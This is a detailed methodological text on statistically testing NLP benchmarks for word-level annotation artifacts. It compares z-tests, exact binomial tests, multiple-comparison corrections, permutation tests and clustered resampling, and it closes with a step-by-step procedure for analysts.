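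Two imaginary SNLI words show how z and mutual information differ. One occurs 50 times, 90% of them with the same label, which gives z = 8.5. The other occurs 50,000 times, only 40% of them with the same label, which gives z = 31.6. The common word ranks higher by z, but the rare word ranks higher by mutual information. Neither ranking is simply right, because the rare word predicts the label much better where it occurs, but the common word occurs a thousand times as often and the evidence that its association is real is far stronger.

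The words with the highest z-statistics were ordinary ones. For sentences that might be true, they were "for" and "to". For sentences that are definitely true, "there" came first and "near" fifth. The habits that Gururangan and colleagues described offer a plausible explanation. Workers often made a sentence merely possible by adding a purpose, as in one about a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". The instructions also used puppies running "to catch a stick" as an example of a possible sentence, and their example of a true one, about animals outdoors, began with "There". Gururangan and colleagues had noticed the purpose clauses, but ranking words by strength of association favours rarer, more one-sided words than "to".

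An analyst can also miss such words by removing them before testing. *No More Distractions* (2024) repeated this kind of analysis on SNLI, using a statistic that measures how far a token's shares of the three labels depart from one third each. It again found "nobody", along with "cat" and "friends"; "nobody" appeared with the label for false sentences 99% of the time. But the analysis first removed *stop words*, very common words that researchers often filter out as uninformative. Standard lists include "for", "to" and "there", so this step would exclude three of the four words above.

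Mutual information is still used. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applied a variant of it to pairs of neighbouring words and found that "nobody is" and "nobody has" occurred only in false sentences. The two methods agree on near-certain cues like these but differ on mild associations in common words, the kind that four-option questions are most likely to contain.

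### Choosing the base rate when labels are unbalanced

The wrong p0 can make every common word look like a cue. Suppose an uninformative word occurs in 400 option rows, of which 100 are correct. With a p0 of 0.25, its z is 0. An analyst who set p0 to 0.5 because there are two labels, correct and incorrect, would get a z of −10 and conclude that the word strongly marks incorrect options. If every question in a benchmark has four options and one correct answer, p0 is 0.25. For benchmarks without a fixed format like this, the analyst has to estimate the base rate.

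Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *CKBP v2* with a collection of about 5,000 commonsense statements. Each statement links two everyday events, for example as cause and effect, and a system must judge whether the link is plausible. Experts judged only about 22% of the statements plausible, so the researchers set p0 for each label to that label's share of the whole collection, roughly 0.22 for "plausible" and 0.78 for "implausible", and drew a separate curve for each. They used α = 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction for 3,852 words, ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and found 83 significant words.

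This choice of p0 slightly changes the null hypothesis. Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as one where all labels are equally likely given any single token. That cannot hold for every word in a collection where 78% of statements are implausible. Fang and colleagues instead tested whether the label proportions for a word differ from the collection average. Under this test, an overall imbalance between the labels does not count as an artifact, even though a system could exploit it by always answering "implausible".

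Fang and colleagues consider 83 words relatively few and, since the words are not very frequent, unlikely to harm the evaluation. But the proportion of tested words is higher than 83 out of 3,852, because that total includes the words they excluded as too rare. Cues for "implausible" are also much harder to detect than cues for "plausible", because 78% of the statements are implausible and a word's share can rise only from there to 100%. With one-sided tests at their corrected level, a word that occurs 20 times is significant for "plausible" if at least 13 of the statements containing it are plausible. A word found *only* in implausible statements needs about 75 occurrences to be significant. Four-option rows have a similar imbalance, so words found only in wrong answers are harder to detect there than words found only in right ones.

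A better reason for the minimum count than the paper's is that the normal approximation is unreliable for small counts. By NIST's rule, the minimum in this collection would be 23. The paper's reason is that rarer words are not statistically significant, but a word that occurred ten times, always in plausible statements, would have a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which would pass even the corrected threshold.

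Using a single p0 can also hide differences between parts of a dataset. In CKBP v2, about 35% of the statements built entirely from existing knowledge bases are plausible, compared with 12% of a group that includes events from outside them. Consider a word that occurs 400 times, only in the second group, and is in plausible statements 12% of the time. The word carries no information within its group, but its z against the overall base rate is about −4.7, which is significant even after the correction. The plausible share also varies with the type of link, from about 12% for one event hindering another to 30% for effects on a person. Fang and colleagues left the names of the links out of their vocabulary, but a word that mostly accompanies one type of link can still differ from the overall base rate because that link does.

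In a multiple-choice benchmark that mixes questions with three, four and five options, a word that occurs mostly in five-option questions will be correct about 20% of the time even if it reveals nothing. The analyst can avoid mistaking this for a signal by calculating the chance rate p0 separately for each token, as the average of 1/k over the rows that contain it, where k is the number of options.

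## Correcting for thousands of words tested at once

The invented word's p-value, about two in a million, is right for a single word chosen in advance. But analysts usually test a benchmark's whole vocabulary and then look at the words with the highest z-values. Among thousands of words, some will score high by chance.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 different words and none of them carries any information. At α = 0.01 in each tail, up to about 100 words will seem to mark correct options and another 100 will seem to mark incorrect ones. The actual numbers would be somewhat lower, because some words are too rare to reach significance. For example, a word that occurs five times, always in wrong options, has a z of only −1.29. Even so, a list of 100 such words would look like strong evidence against the benchmark, though all of them would be there by chance. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference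 in fMRI Analysis* gives a larger example from brain research, in which 100,000 tests at α = 0.05 make about 5,000 points in the brain look active when none is.

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold α by the number of tests. With 10,000 words and α = 0.01, a word counts as significant only if its p-value is at most one in a million. This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of even one false alarm among all the tests, at or below α.

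The guarantee holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). If each of ten thousand tests has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 1%. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) derives the correction this way. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters here because words occur together. Overlap between false alarms can only lower the chance of at least one below the sum. For example, if two uninformative words always appeared in the same options, that chance would be one in a million instead of two in a million. If all the tests were independent, the chance of any false alarm would be 0.995%, so the correction would be hardly stricter than necessary.

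Ashida and Sugawara used α = 0.01 with this correction for their four benchmarks. The last column below shows how many of the invented word's 400 options would have to be correct for the word to pass.

| Benchmark | Vocabulary size | Highest p-value allowed | z needed | Correct options needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 3,990 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.56 | 140 |
| CosmosQA | 9,688 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 142 |
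| QuAIL | 15,472 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.84 | 142 |
| RACE | 35,762 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.00 | 144 |

The vocabulary sizes for QuAIL and RACE come from the paper's appendix. A figure caption in the paper swaps them, which is less plausible because RACE has nearly 28,000 passages and QuAIL has 800.

The invented word, with 140 correct options, passes with the smallest vocabulary and fails with the other three. It passes in any vocabulary of up to about 5,200 words. The threshold rises with the number of words tested because the highest of 35,762 chance results will usually be more extreme than the highest of 3,990. Four more correct options out of 400 would take the word past every threshold in the table, so an analyst who reports only "significant" or "not significant" hides how close the result was.

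### What the correction misses

A stricter threshold also excludes real cues. With a base rate of 0.25, the smallest share of correct options that counts as significant is:

| Rows containing the word | No correction (z = 2.33) | Large vocabulary (z = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an association of a given size when it really exists. Take a word whose options are correct 30% of the time in the long run. The analyst has about an even chance of detecting it when the threshold is also 0.30, because p̂ is then as likely to land above the threshold as below it. At z = 5 this requires

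5 × √(0.25 × 0.75/n) = 0.05

which gives n = 1,875, or about 1,900 occurrences. Without the correction, about 400 would be enough. For a 90% chance of detection at z = 5, the word would have to occur about 3,000 times.

In a small benchmark, few words are common enough to be detected. The training part of Possible Stories has 3,404 questions, which give 13,616 option rows. Even at its lower threshold of 4.56, a word with a true rate of 30% needs about 1,560 rows for an even chance of detection, so it would have to appear in more than a tenth of all options. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* similarly warns that medical studies with 10,000 tests at α = 0.05 can need an extremely large sample to reach the corrected level.

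The test can therefore miss many mild cues. If 100 words each have 400 rows and a true rate of 30%, each has less than a 1% chance of being detected at z = 5, and more often than not the analyst would find none of them. Finding no significant words is weak evidence that a benchmark has no mild cues, especially if the benchmark is small.

### Which tests to count together

The analyst also has to decide which tests to count when dividing α. This group is called the *family* of tests, and there is often more than one defensible choice. In the thresholds above, the search for words that mark correct options and the search for words that mark incorrect ones are separate families. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for both searches together, the analyst must count two tests per word. This raises the threshold for Possible Stories from 4.56 to 4.71, and the invented word fails there too.

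An analyst could also put all four benchmarks into one family of 64,912 words, which would raise the threshold to about 5.12. This makes sense for a claim that would be wrong if a single word in any of the benchmarks were a false alarm. Separate families are more natural for separate claims about each benchmark. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) similarly divide the 40 comparisons in a trial of heart-attack treatments into four families by purpose, such as checking that the patient groups were alike at the start or comparing what happened to them after treatment.

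A family can also be much smaller than the vocabulary. If a benchmark builder suspects 20 words, such as "always" and "never", testing only those words requires a z of 3.29, which a word with the invented word's counts would easily exceed. The builder must choose the words before seeing any counts, because picking the 20 most suspicious words from the data and correcting for 20 tests would ignore the thousands of other words already examined.

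### Holm's method

The table compares the Bonferroni correction with its alternatives on five words, with α set to 0.05 to keep the numbers readable. Each cell in the last three columns gives the method's p-value cutoff for that place in the list.

| Word | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
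| C | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, A, B, C and D are all significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only A is.

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with α/5. Word A passes, which leaves four words, so the analyst compares B's p-value with α/4 = 0.0125. B also passes. C's p-value is above α/3 = 0.0167, so the analyst stops at this first failure and accepts only A and B.

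The limits become more lenient as the analyst moves down the list, yet the chance of any false alarm stays at or below α. Suppose three of the five words are uninformative. By Boole's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that all three have p-values above α/3. In that case, if the analyst reaches the first of them, at most two words have passed, so at least three remain and the limit is at most α/3. The uninformative word therefore fails, and the procedure stops.

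Holm's method, like the Bonferroni correction, keeps the risk of flagging even one word by mistake to at most 5%. It flags every word that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so Holm argues that it should replace Bonferroni wherever people use that correction to test hypotheses. In an example with ten tests, six of them with real effects, the chance of detecting both weaker effects rose from 44% with Bonferroni to 57% with Holm's method.

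The gain from Holm's method almost vanishes when the vocabulary is large. If 100 words out of 10,000 have already passed, the analyst divides α by 9,900 instead of 10,000, and the z needed drops from 4.753 to 4.751. In a vocabulary of 35,762, the invented word would pass only after more than 30,000 other words had passed. Using Holm's method does no harm, but it is unlikely to recover many missed cues.

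### Limiting the share of false discoveries

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the *false discovery rate* instead of the chance of any mistake. This rate is the expected share of false alarms among the words declared significant, where the share counts as zero if no word is significant. At a rate of 5%, a list of 100 significant words would contain about five false alarms on average.

The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, then starts with the largest and compares the p-value at rank i with (i/m) × 0.05. E fails because 0.300 is above 0.050, and D fails because 0.045 is above 0.040. C passes because 0.027 is below 0.030, so the analyst declares C significant, along with A and B, which have smaller p-values. If B's p-value had been 0.025, above its own limit of 0.020, the analyst would still have declared B significant because C passes.

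The invented word reaches significance much more easily with this method than with Holm's. With the rate set at 1% and a vocabulary of 35,762, it is significant if at least six other words have smaller p-values. When the data contain many strong cues, the list of significant words can include a few false alarms and still be mostly right. When no word carries any information, every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, and the chance of flagging any word is at most 1%.

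In the heart-attack trial, the extra leniency of the Benjamini and Hochberg method changed the conclusion about deaths. The final family of comparisons had 15 p-values, and the one for deaths in hospital was 0.0095. That missed the Bonferroni limit at α = 0.05, which was 0.0033 and which only three results met. The p-value for deaths was the fourth smallest, and the Benjamini and Hochberg limit for that position is 0.0133, so that method supported the claim that the new treatment reduced deaths.

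The false discovery rate suits a benchmark builder who wants a list of suspicious words for editors to look through, because the builder can tolerate a few false leads. Someone who publishes the claim that one particular word gives away answers needs the stricter standard, because the claim is wrong if that word is a false alarm.

The 1995 proof assumes that the p-values of uninformative words are independent. In answer options they are not, because some words occur in the same phrases and others occur in different options of the same question, only one of which can be correct. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, note that the method also works under some forms of positive dependence, and that a more conservative version needs no assumption about dependence.

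### Shuffling the answer key

A permutation test takes the dependence between words from the data themselves. The idea is to create many versions of the benchmark in which no word can carry information and to record how extreme the luckiest word is in each. For multiple-choice questions, the steps are:

1. Calculate z for each of the five words from the real answer key.
2. In every question, pick one option at random and call it correct, leaving the text of the options alone.
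3. Recalculate the five z-values and write down only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 sets of results, counting the real one.
5. For each word, find the share of the 10,000 recorded maxima that are at least as high as the word's real z. That share is its corrected p-value.

The maximum is the right number to record because at least one false alarm occurs exactly when the largest statistic exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain images. Its method shuffles whole images so that neighbouring points stay together. Keeping each option's text intact likewise keeps its words together.

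The outcome depends on how often the five words occur together as well as on their p-values. Word B's p-value of 0.011 corresponds to a z of 2.29. If the five words were independent, the largest z would reach 2.29 in about 5.4% of the shuffles, and B would narrowly fail at the 5% level. If the words often appeared in the same options, this might happen in only 4.2% of the shuffles, and B would pass. If all five always occurred together, it would happen in 1.1%, the same as for a single test.

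Like Bonferroni and Holm, this method limits the risk of even one false alarm, but it does not become stricter when words duplicate each other. A benchmark builder would prefer it when many words come from the same stock phrases and the full questions are available, not just a table of word counts. Its shuffles also keep exactly one correct option in each question, a constraint the z formula ignores. Its guarantee applies most directly to a benchmark with no cues, because the shuffles simulate one. If some words are real cues, the guarantee holds for the rest only if those cues do not change how the other words' results vary together.

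Word frequencies vary greatly across a full vocabulary, and rare words can produce very high z-values more often than the normal distribution predicts. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* (Gutknecht and Wibral, 2023) describes a version of the permutation test that records the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest test statistic. With exact p-values, this prevents rare words from setting the threshold for all the others.

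### Leaving out words that are too rare

Many words in a benchmark occur too rarely to reach significance, however the answers are arranged. A word that occurs five times, always in the correct answer, has an exact p-value of 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000. If the corrected threshold is one in a million, testing this word cannot produce a discovery or a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction still counts it, which makes the threshold stricter for every other word. Gardner et al. and Fang et al. both divided α by the number of words in the full vocabulary, so their tests were stricter than necessary.

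Gutknecht and Wibral explain a method, due to the statistician Tarone, that corrects only for tests that could reach significance. The analyst finds the smallest whole number k such that no more than k words could reach a p-value of α/k, then divides α by k. Suppose the analyst is looking for words that mark correct options, and 3,000 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 occur at least ten times. At α/3,000, or 3.3 in a million, a word needs at least ten occurrences to reach significance, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.25⁹ with nine occurrences, which is too large, and 0.25¹⁰ with ten, which is small enough. Exactly 3,000 words occur that often, so k is 3,000. The required z falls from 4.75 to 4.50, and the invented word passes.

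A word that occurs n times, always in wrong options, has a p-value of 0.75ⁿ, so it must occur at least 49 times for the p-value to fall below one in a million. The analyst can therefore leave out more words when searching for this kind of cue, because words that occur less often can't reach that threshold.

The decision to drop a word must depend only on its total count, not on how many of the options containing it are correct. Suppose an analyst starts with 10,000 uninformative words, keeps the 100 with the highest z-values, and corrects for 100 tests. The p-value limit is then 0.01/100, or one in 10,000, so about one of the original words will meet it by luck and be among the 100 kept. If the words are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% instead of the intended 1%. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) states that, in general, the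 correction is biased unless the filter removes uninformative items with equal probability across the whole range of p-values.

Selecting by total count avoids this bias. If a word carries no information, knowing that it occurs in 400 options doesn't help predict whether more than 100 of them will be correct. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* applies the same reasoning in a program that compares gene activity. The program drops genes with low average counts before correcting for the number of tests.

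In a study of 12,625 genes from 79 leukaemia patients, Bourgon and colleagues found that filtering out the genes whose activity varied least across all patients increased discoveries by up to 50%. Removing half the genes at random cut discoveries by about half, so the gain came from discarding genes unlikely to yield discoveries, not simply from running fewer tests.

They also found that ignoring the labels is not always enough. For example, a filter can divide the patients into two clusters without using the diagnosis and keep only the genes that differ between the clusters. If the clusters happen to match the diagnosis, the filter has in effect selected the genes with the best results. A similar problem can arise when an analyst tries minimum word counts of 5, 10 and 20 and reports whichever gives the longest list of cues. The analyst has then used the labels to choose the filter, even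 though each minimum on its own depends only on total counts.

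## Where the standard test misjudges rare, repeated and clustered words

Correcting for thousands of tests works only if the p-values are accurate. The z-test calculates them from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare words and very small probabilities. It also treats every option as an independent draw, which is wrong when a word appears in several options of the same question, and risky when most of its appearances come from a few passages or one writer.

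### Rare words and the exact binomial test

If a word occurs in two options from different four-option questions, and both options are correct, its z is 2.45. This is above the 2.33 needed at α = 0.01, so the word is significant under the z-test. But an uninformative word that occurs twice would be in the correct option both times with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Among 1,000 such words, the z-test would raise about 62 false alarms instead of the 10 that the analyst accepted.

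The *exact binomial test* avoids the normal distribution and adds up the probabilities of every result at least as extreme as the real one:

P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, i) × p0^i × (1 − p0)^(n − i), for i from c to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n rows are correct. For a word that marks incorrect options, the sum runs from 0 to c instead. Any statistics package can compute either sum in a fraction of a second.

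Rare words make up most of any vocabulary. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, counted 52,921 different words in 500,000 English sentences from the Canadian parliament. About a third of them occurred once, and 60.5% occurred at most five times. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, warned language researchers that z-scores greatly exaggerate the significance of rare events. In one of his examples, a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of text. The chance of it appearing at least once in 100 words is 9.5%, but the normal distribution gives 0.22%.

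Gardner and colleagues note that their z-statistic depends on a normal approximation that holds for large n. How large n must be depends on the significance threshold. NIST's rule of thumb would allow the approximation for a word that appears in 20 answer options when each question has four options. But correcting for the 3,990 words tested in Possible Stories lowers the p-value threshold to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. At that threshold, the z-test flags the word if 14 of its 20 options are correct. The exact probability of getting at least 14 by chance is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, about twelve times the threshold, and the exact test flags the word only if at least 16 are correct.

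### Why the approximation is worst in the far tail

Even 400 rows are not enough to make the approximation safe. These are the two p-values for a word with 400 rows, at three different counts:

| Correct options out of 400 | z | Normal p-value | Exact p-value | Exact ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.31 | 0.0105 | 0.0133 | 1.3 |
| 140 | 4.62 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 |
| 160 | 6.93 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15 |

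The normal curve is symmetric, while the true distribution is skewed to the right because the count can exceed its expected value of 100 by up to 300 but fall short by at most 100. High counts are therefore somewhat more likely than the normal curve implies. At 140 correct options, the true probability of one more is 61% of the probability of 140 itself, whereas the normal curve gives 58%. Each further step multiplies in another small error, so the total error grows with distance from the expected value. Dividing α by thousands moves the significance threshold far into the upper tail, where many of these errors have accumulated.

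The middle row shows the invented word. Its exact p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ is above the limit for Possible Stories, the only one of the four benchmarks where it had passed, so it now passes on none. To pass there, it would need 142 correct options instead of 140. It also no longer passes with Tarone's method in a vocabulary of 10,000, where the limit was 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. With the plain Bonferroni correction, it is now significant only in vocabularies of up to about 1,900 words.

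Dunning's remedy was the *log-likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the counts are under the observed share and under the base rate. For the invented word it gives a p-value of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, much closer to the exact figure. But it is still an approximation, and Moore shows that even *Fisher's exact test*, which takes more computing than the binomial test, is practical for samples of up to 10¹¹. Fisher's test is useful when the base rate must be estimated from the data. *KTAE* (2025), a method for training models on mathematics, uses Fisher's test to measure how strongly each token is associated with correct solutions, because the method may compare only 8 or 16 solutions at a time. In four-option questions the base rate is known, so the binomial test is enough.

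### Words for correct and incorrect options are not equally easy to flag

At the same corrected level, a word that always appears with one label becomes significant after this many occurrences:

| Word found only in | z-test | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| correct options | 7 | 10 |
| incorrect options | 63 | 45 |

Part of the gap between the rows is real, because three options in four are wrong, but the z-test exaggerates it. The test flags too many words as signs of a correct option and too few as signs of an incorrect one, which distorts any comparison of the two lists.

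The same bias affects frequent words. Suppose a word appears in 400 options, 60 of them correct, which is as far below the expected 100 as the invented word is above it. Its z-score of −4.62 misses the significance threshold for CosmosQA's 9,688 words, but its exact p-value of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ meets it.

Some exact tests also remain controversial, as Agresti (2001) reports in *Exact inference for categorical data*. A common complaint is that exact tests are too cautious. At α = 0.01, a word that appears in four options is significant only if all four are correct, which happens by chance 0.4% of the time. The analyst therefore accepts a lower risk of false positives than intended and misses some cues.

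For rare words, the exact confidence interval is also safer than the Wilson interval, which comes from the same z-statistic as the token test. For the word seen twice, both times in correct options, the Wilson interval runs from 0.34 to 1 and so excludes the base rate, while the exact interval runs from 0.16 to 1 and includes it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test scores of language models and found that the usual 95% interval, based on the normal distribution, contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the exact interval, which they consider too wide.

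Rare words can be informative as a group, even though no test can show that a particular word with five occurrences is a cue at the corrected level. Moore demonstrates this with English and French words that each occur once in 500,000 pairs of translated sentences. For any one English word and one French word, the chance of appearing in the same sentence pair is one in 500,000. There are 391 million such combinations, so chance should produce about 782 matches. The data contained 19,312, so only about 4% were likely to be accidental. In a benchmark, 2,000 uninformative words with five occurrences each should include about two that appear only in correct options. If an analyst found 30, most would probably be real cues, although the test could not identify which ones. Such a count would be less reliable if words occurred together in the same options.

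### The same word in several options of one question

The binomial test, like the z-test, assumes that each row is correct or incorrect independently of the others. Within a question this is false, because exactly one option is correct. If a word appears in m of the k options, the number of correct options containing it is either 1, with probability m/k, or 0. Its variance is therefore

(m/k) × (1 − m/k)

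and not the m × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k) that independent rows would have. For four options:

| Options containing the word (m) | Chance that the correct option has it | True variance | Variance assumed by the z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.3750 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.7500 |

The z-test assumes the right amount of random variation only when the word is in a single option of a question. If the word is in more than one, the test assumes too much variation and understates the evidence. For example, a question with the word in all four options provides no evidence about whether the word gives away the answer, yet the z-test still adds random variation for four rows.

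The corrected statistic adds up expected counts and variances question by question:

z = (c − Σ m/k) / √( Σ (m/k)(1 − m/k) )

Suppose the invented word's 400 rows come from 200 questions with the word in two options each. The expected number of correct options is still 100, but the standard deviation drops from 8.66 to 7.07 and z rises from 4.62 to 5.66. The exact p-value is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, low enough for the word to pass in all four benchmarks.

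The difference can be much larger for common words. A word might appear in all four options of 900 questions and in a single option of 100 others, where that option is correct 45 times. Of its 3,700 rows, 25.5% are correct options, and its ordinary z is 0.76, so it looks harmless. The 900 questions add nothing to the corrected variance, and the corrected z is 4.62.

When there are two options, the test counts only questions where one option has the word and the other does not. Niven and Kao call these questions applicable, and they define a word's productivity as the share of them in which the right option has the word. The test therefore compares productivity with the 50% expected from coin tosses. In ARCT's 1,210 training questions, "not" separates the options in about 800 and appears in the right one in 65% of those, which gives a z of about 8.5. In COPA, "a" separates the options in 106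 questions and appears in the right one in 57.5% of them. This gives a z of only 1.55, so the small gain over chance could easily be luck.

Repetition *within* an option has the opposite effect. Gardner and colleagues count each appearance of a word separately, even though two appearances in one option always have the same label. If the invented word's 400 appearances came from 200 options that each contained it twice, and 70 of those options were correct, the z-test would still give 4.62. Counting each option once gives 3.27.

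### Shuffling the correct answer within each question

When m differs between questions, the exact distribution is no longer binomial, but a program can build it one question at a time. If a word is in one option of the first question and two options of the second, the chance that neither correct answer contains it is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, the chance that both do is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the chance that exactly one does is the remaining 1/2. Adding each further question in the same way gives the exact probability of every possible count.

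Shuffling the answer key, as in the permutation test for a whole vocabulary, gives the same answer approximately and is easier to adapt. To test a single word, the analyst shuffles B times and each time counts the correct options that contain the word. If h of the shuffles give a count at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

(h + 1) / (B + 1)

The ones added in the formula count the real answer key as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, uses the same formula. Mildenberger (2023) uses it in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* to find words that are typical of one collection of texts. Mildenberger also suggests shuffling separately within groups when a collection mixes, say, tweets and newspaper articles. Here each question is such a group.

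The lowest p-value that B shuffles can produce is 1/(B + 1). The analyst therefore needs at least 398,999 shuffles to meet the corrected limit for 3,990 words, and about 3.6 million for the largest of the four vocabularies, which has 35,762 words. Mildenberger recommends a short first run for all words and a much longer one only for those with low p-values. The analyst can avoid running so many shuffles by calculating the distribution exactly, or by comparing each word with the most extreme word in every shuffle, as the vocabulary-wide test does. In that comparison, z should have the question-by-question variance in its denominator.

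### Words that belong to one passage or one writer

Shuffling within questions still treats different questions as independent, but several questions about a passage may depend on the same fact. In a story where Maria does most of the work, "Maria" may be the right answer to four questions out of five, even though the name doesn't help identify the right answer in other stories. Questions by the same writer may also share habits of wording. For example, one crowdworker may often begin correct answers with "simply" while nobody else does.

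Suppose one writer produced 60 of the 400 options with the invented word, and 55 of those are correct. That leaves 85 correct options among the other 340, exactly 25%. The word predicts the answer in this writer's questions, and a model could learn that. But the pattern isn't evidence of how people in general write options, and it wouldn't help a model answer questions by anyone else.

Linguists have often met this problem when comparing word frequencies between collections of texts. In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) compared how often male and female authors used the name "Matilda" in British fiction. Men used it 408 times and women 169 times, and standard tests gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference. But the name appeared in only 5 of 409 texts, and all 408 uses by men were in one of them. A test that resampled whole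 texts gave a p-value of 0.78.

They then divided 400 texts at random into two halves, 500 times, so that any difference between the halves was due to chance. On such halves, a sound test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The common chi-squared test failed to do this for 57.6% of the 3,302 words examined, and Dunning's log-likelihood ratio failed for 65%. Both tests treat every word in a text as a separate draw. An exact test would not have helped, since it makes the same assumption. Resampling whole texts reduced the share of words with unevenly spread p-values to 3.6%.

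Kilgarriff (2005) argues more radically, in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, that a test with enough data will reject the null hypothesis for almost any word, because people do not choose words at random. In a similar experiment, he divided 820 long texts randomly into two halves and compared the ten most common words. His measure of the difference between the halves averaged 18.8, far above the 0.5 expected from independent draws. Koplenig (2019) goes further and urges linguists to abandon such tests, because collections of texts do not meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language as a whole.

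Lijffijt and colleagues accept Kilgarriff's criticism of treating words as independent, but propose treating *texts* as independent instead. This position is more useful for benchmarks. An analyst can test a claim about one existing answer key without a random sample of language, by asking how often a random key would fit the word as well as the real one does. Koplenig's objection is stronger against a claim about how people write questions, because that claim needs enough passages and writers to represent those not in the data.

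### Resampling by passage or writer

To resample by writer, the analyst draws writers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as the benchmark has. Each draw includes all of that writer's questions. The analyst then recalculates the word's share of correct options and repeats this a few thousand times. With the 60 options from one writer, about 37% of the resamples would leave that writer out, and the word's share in those would be close to 25%. The range of results therefore includes the base rate, so the analyst cannot call the word a general cue. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples groups of questions about the same passage in this way.

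A formula gives a quicker check. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates *clustered standard errors* for model scores, which allow for similarity between questions in the same group. Adapted to a word that appears in one option per question, the idea is to find each writer's excess, d, the number of correct options with the word minus the number expected by chance:

z = Σ d / √( Σ d² )

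Each sum has one term per writer. The prolific writer's 60 options include 55 correct answers, 40 more than the 15 expected by chance. If the other 340 options all come from different writers, z is 0.98, compared with 4.10 if all 400 did.

The effect of grouping varies between benchmarks. Miller found that allowing for shared passages increased the standard error of scores for Anthropic's models by only 10% on RACE's high-school questions, but tripled it on DROP, which has far more questions per passage. Words may be more concentrated than scores, since a character's name can be confined to a single story. But even a 10% increase would reduce the invented word's z from 4.62 to 4.20, below the threshold for all four benchmarks.

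Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still produced intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Lijffijt and colleagues found that resampling was unreliable for infrequent words concentrated in few texts. *TokEval* does not calculate its permutation statistic for fewer than five families of tokenizers. A few thousand resamples also cannot establish a p-value of one in a million, so resampling is better for checking words that have already passed an exact test than for searching a whole vocabulary.

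### A procedure for the analyst

1. Before looking at the labels, decide how to split the text into tokens, what minimum count to use and which α to accept. Count each option once per word, however often the word occurs in it.
2. For every word and question, record how many options contain the word and whether the correct one does. Set aside questions where all the options contain it, or none.
3. Calculate exact p-values in both directions. If the word is never in more than one option of a question, use the binomial test. Otherwise, build the distribution question by question, or shuffle the correct answers. Where questions share a set of options, as in Possible Stories, shuffle them together.
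4. Correct for all the words tested and for both directions. Leave out only words whose total counts are too low to reach significance.
5. For each word that passes, count the passages and writers behind it. Remove the one that contributes most to the excess and recalculate. Then resample by passage and, if the benchmark identifies its writers, by writer, and keep the wider of the two intervals.
6. If the benchmark is large enough, search for cues in half the passages and test only those words, in the direction already found, on the other half. With 20 candidates the limit is 0.01/20, which an exact test can reach with far fewer rows. Keep each writer's questions in the same half, so that one person's habit cannot confirm itself.
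7. Report each word's share of correct options with an interval, the number of questions in which it separates the options, and the number of passages and writers, alongside the p-value. Read a sample of the questions to see whether the word itself, a stock phrase or a recurring topic explains the pattern.

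## What the tests found in RACE, CosmosQA, QuAIL and Possible Stories

Ashida and Sugawara ran the token test on four reading benchmarks to support their claim that the answer options in their own benchmark, Possible Stories, contain very few annotation artifacts. No word in Possible Stories passed the corrected threshold, while dozens passed in each of RACE, CosmosQA and QuAIL. Both the way workers wrote Possible Stories and its small size help explain this difference.

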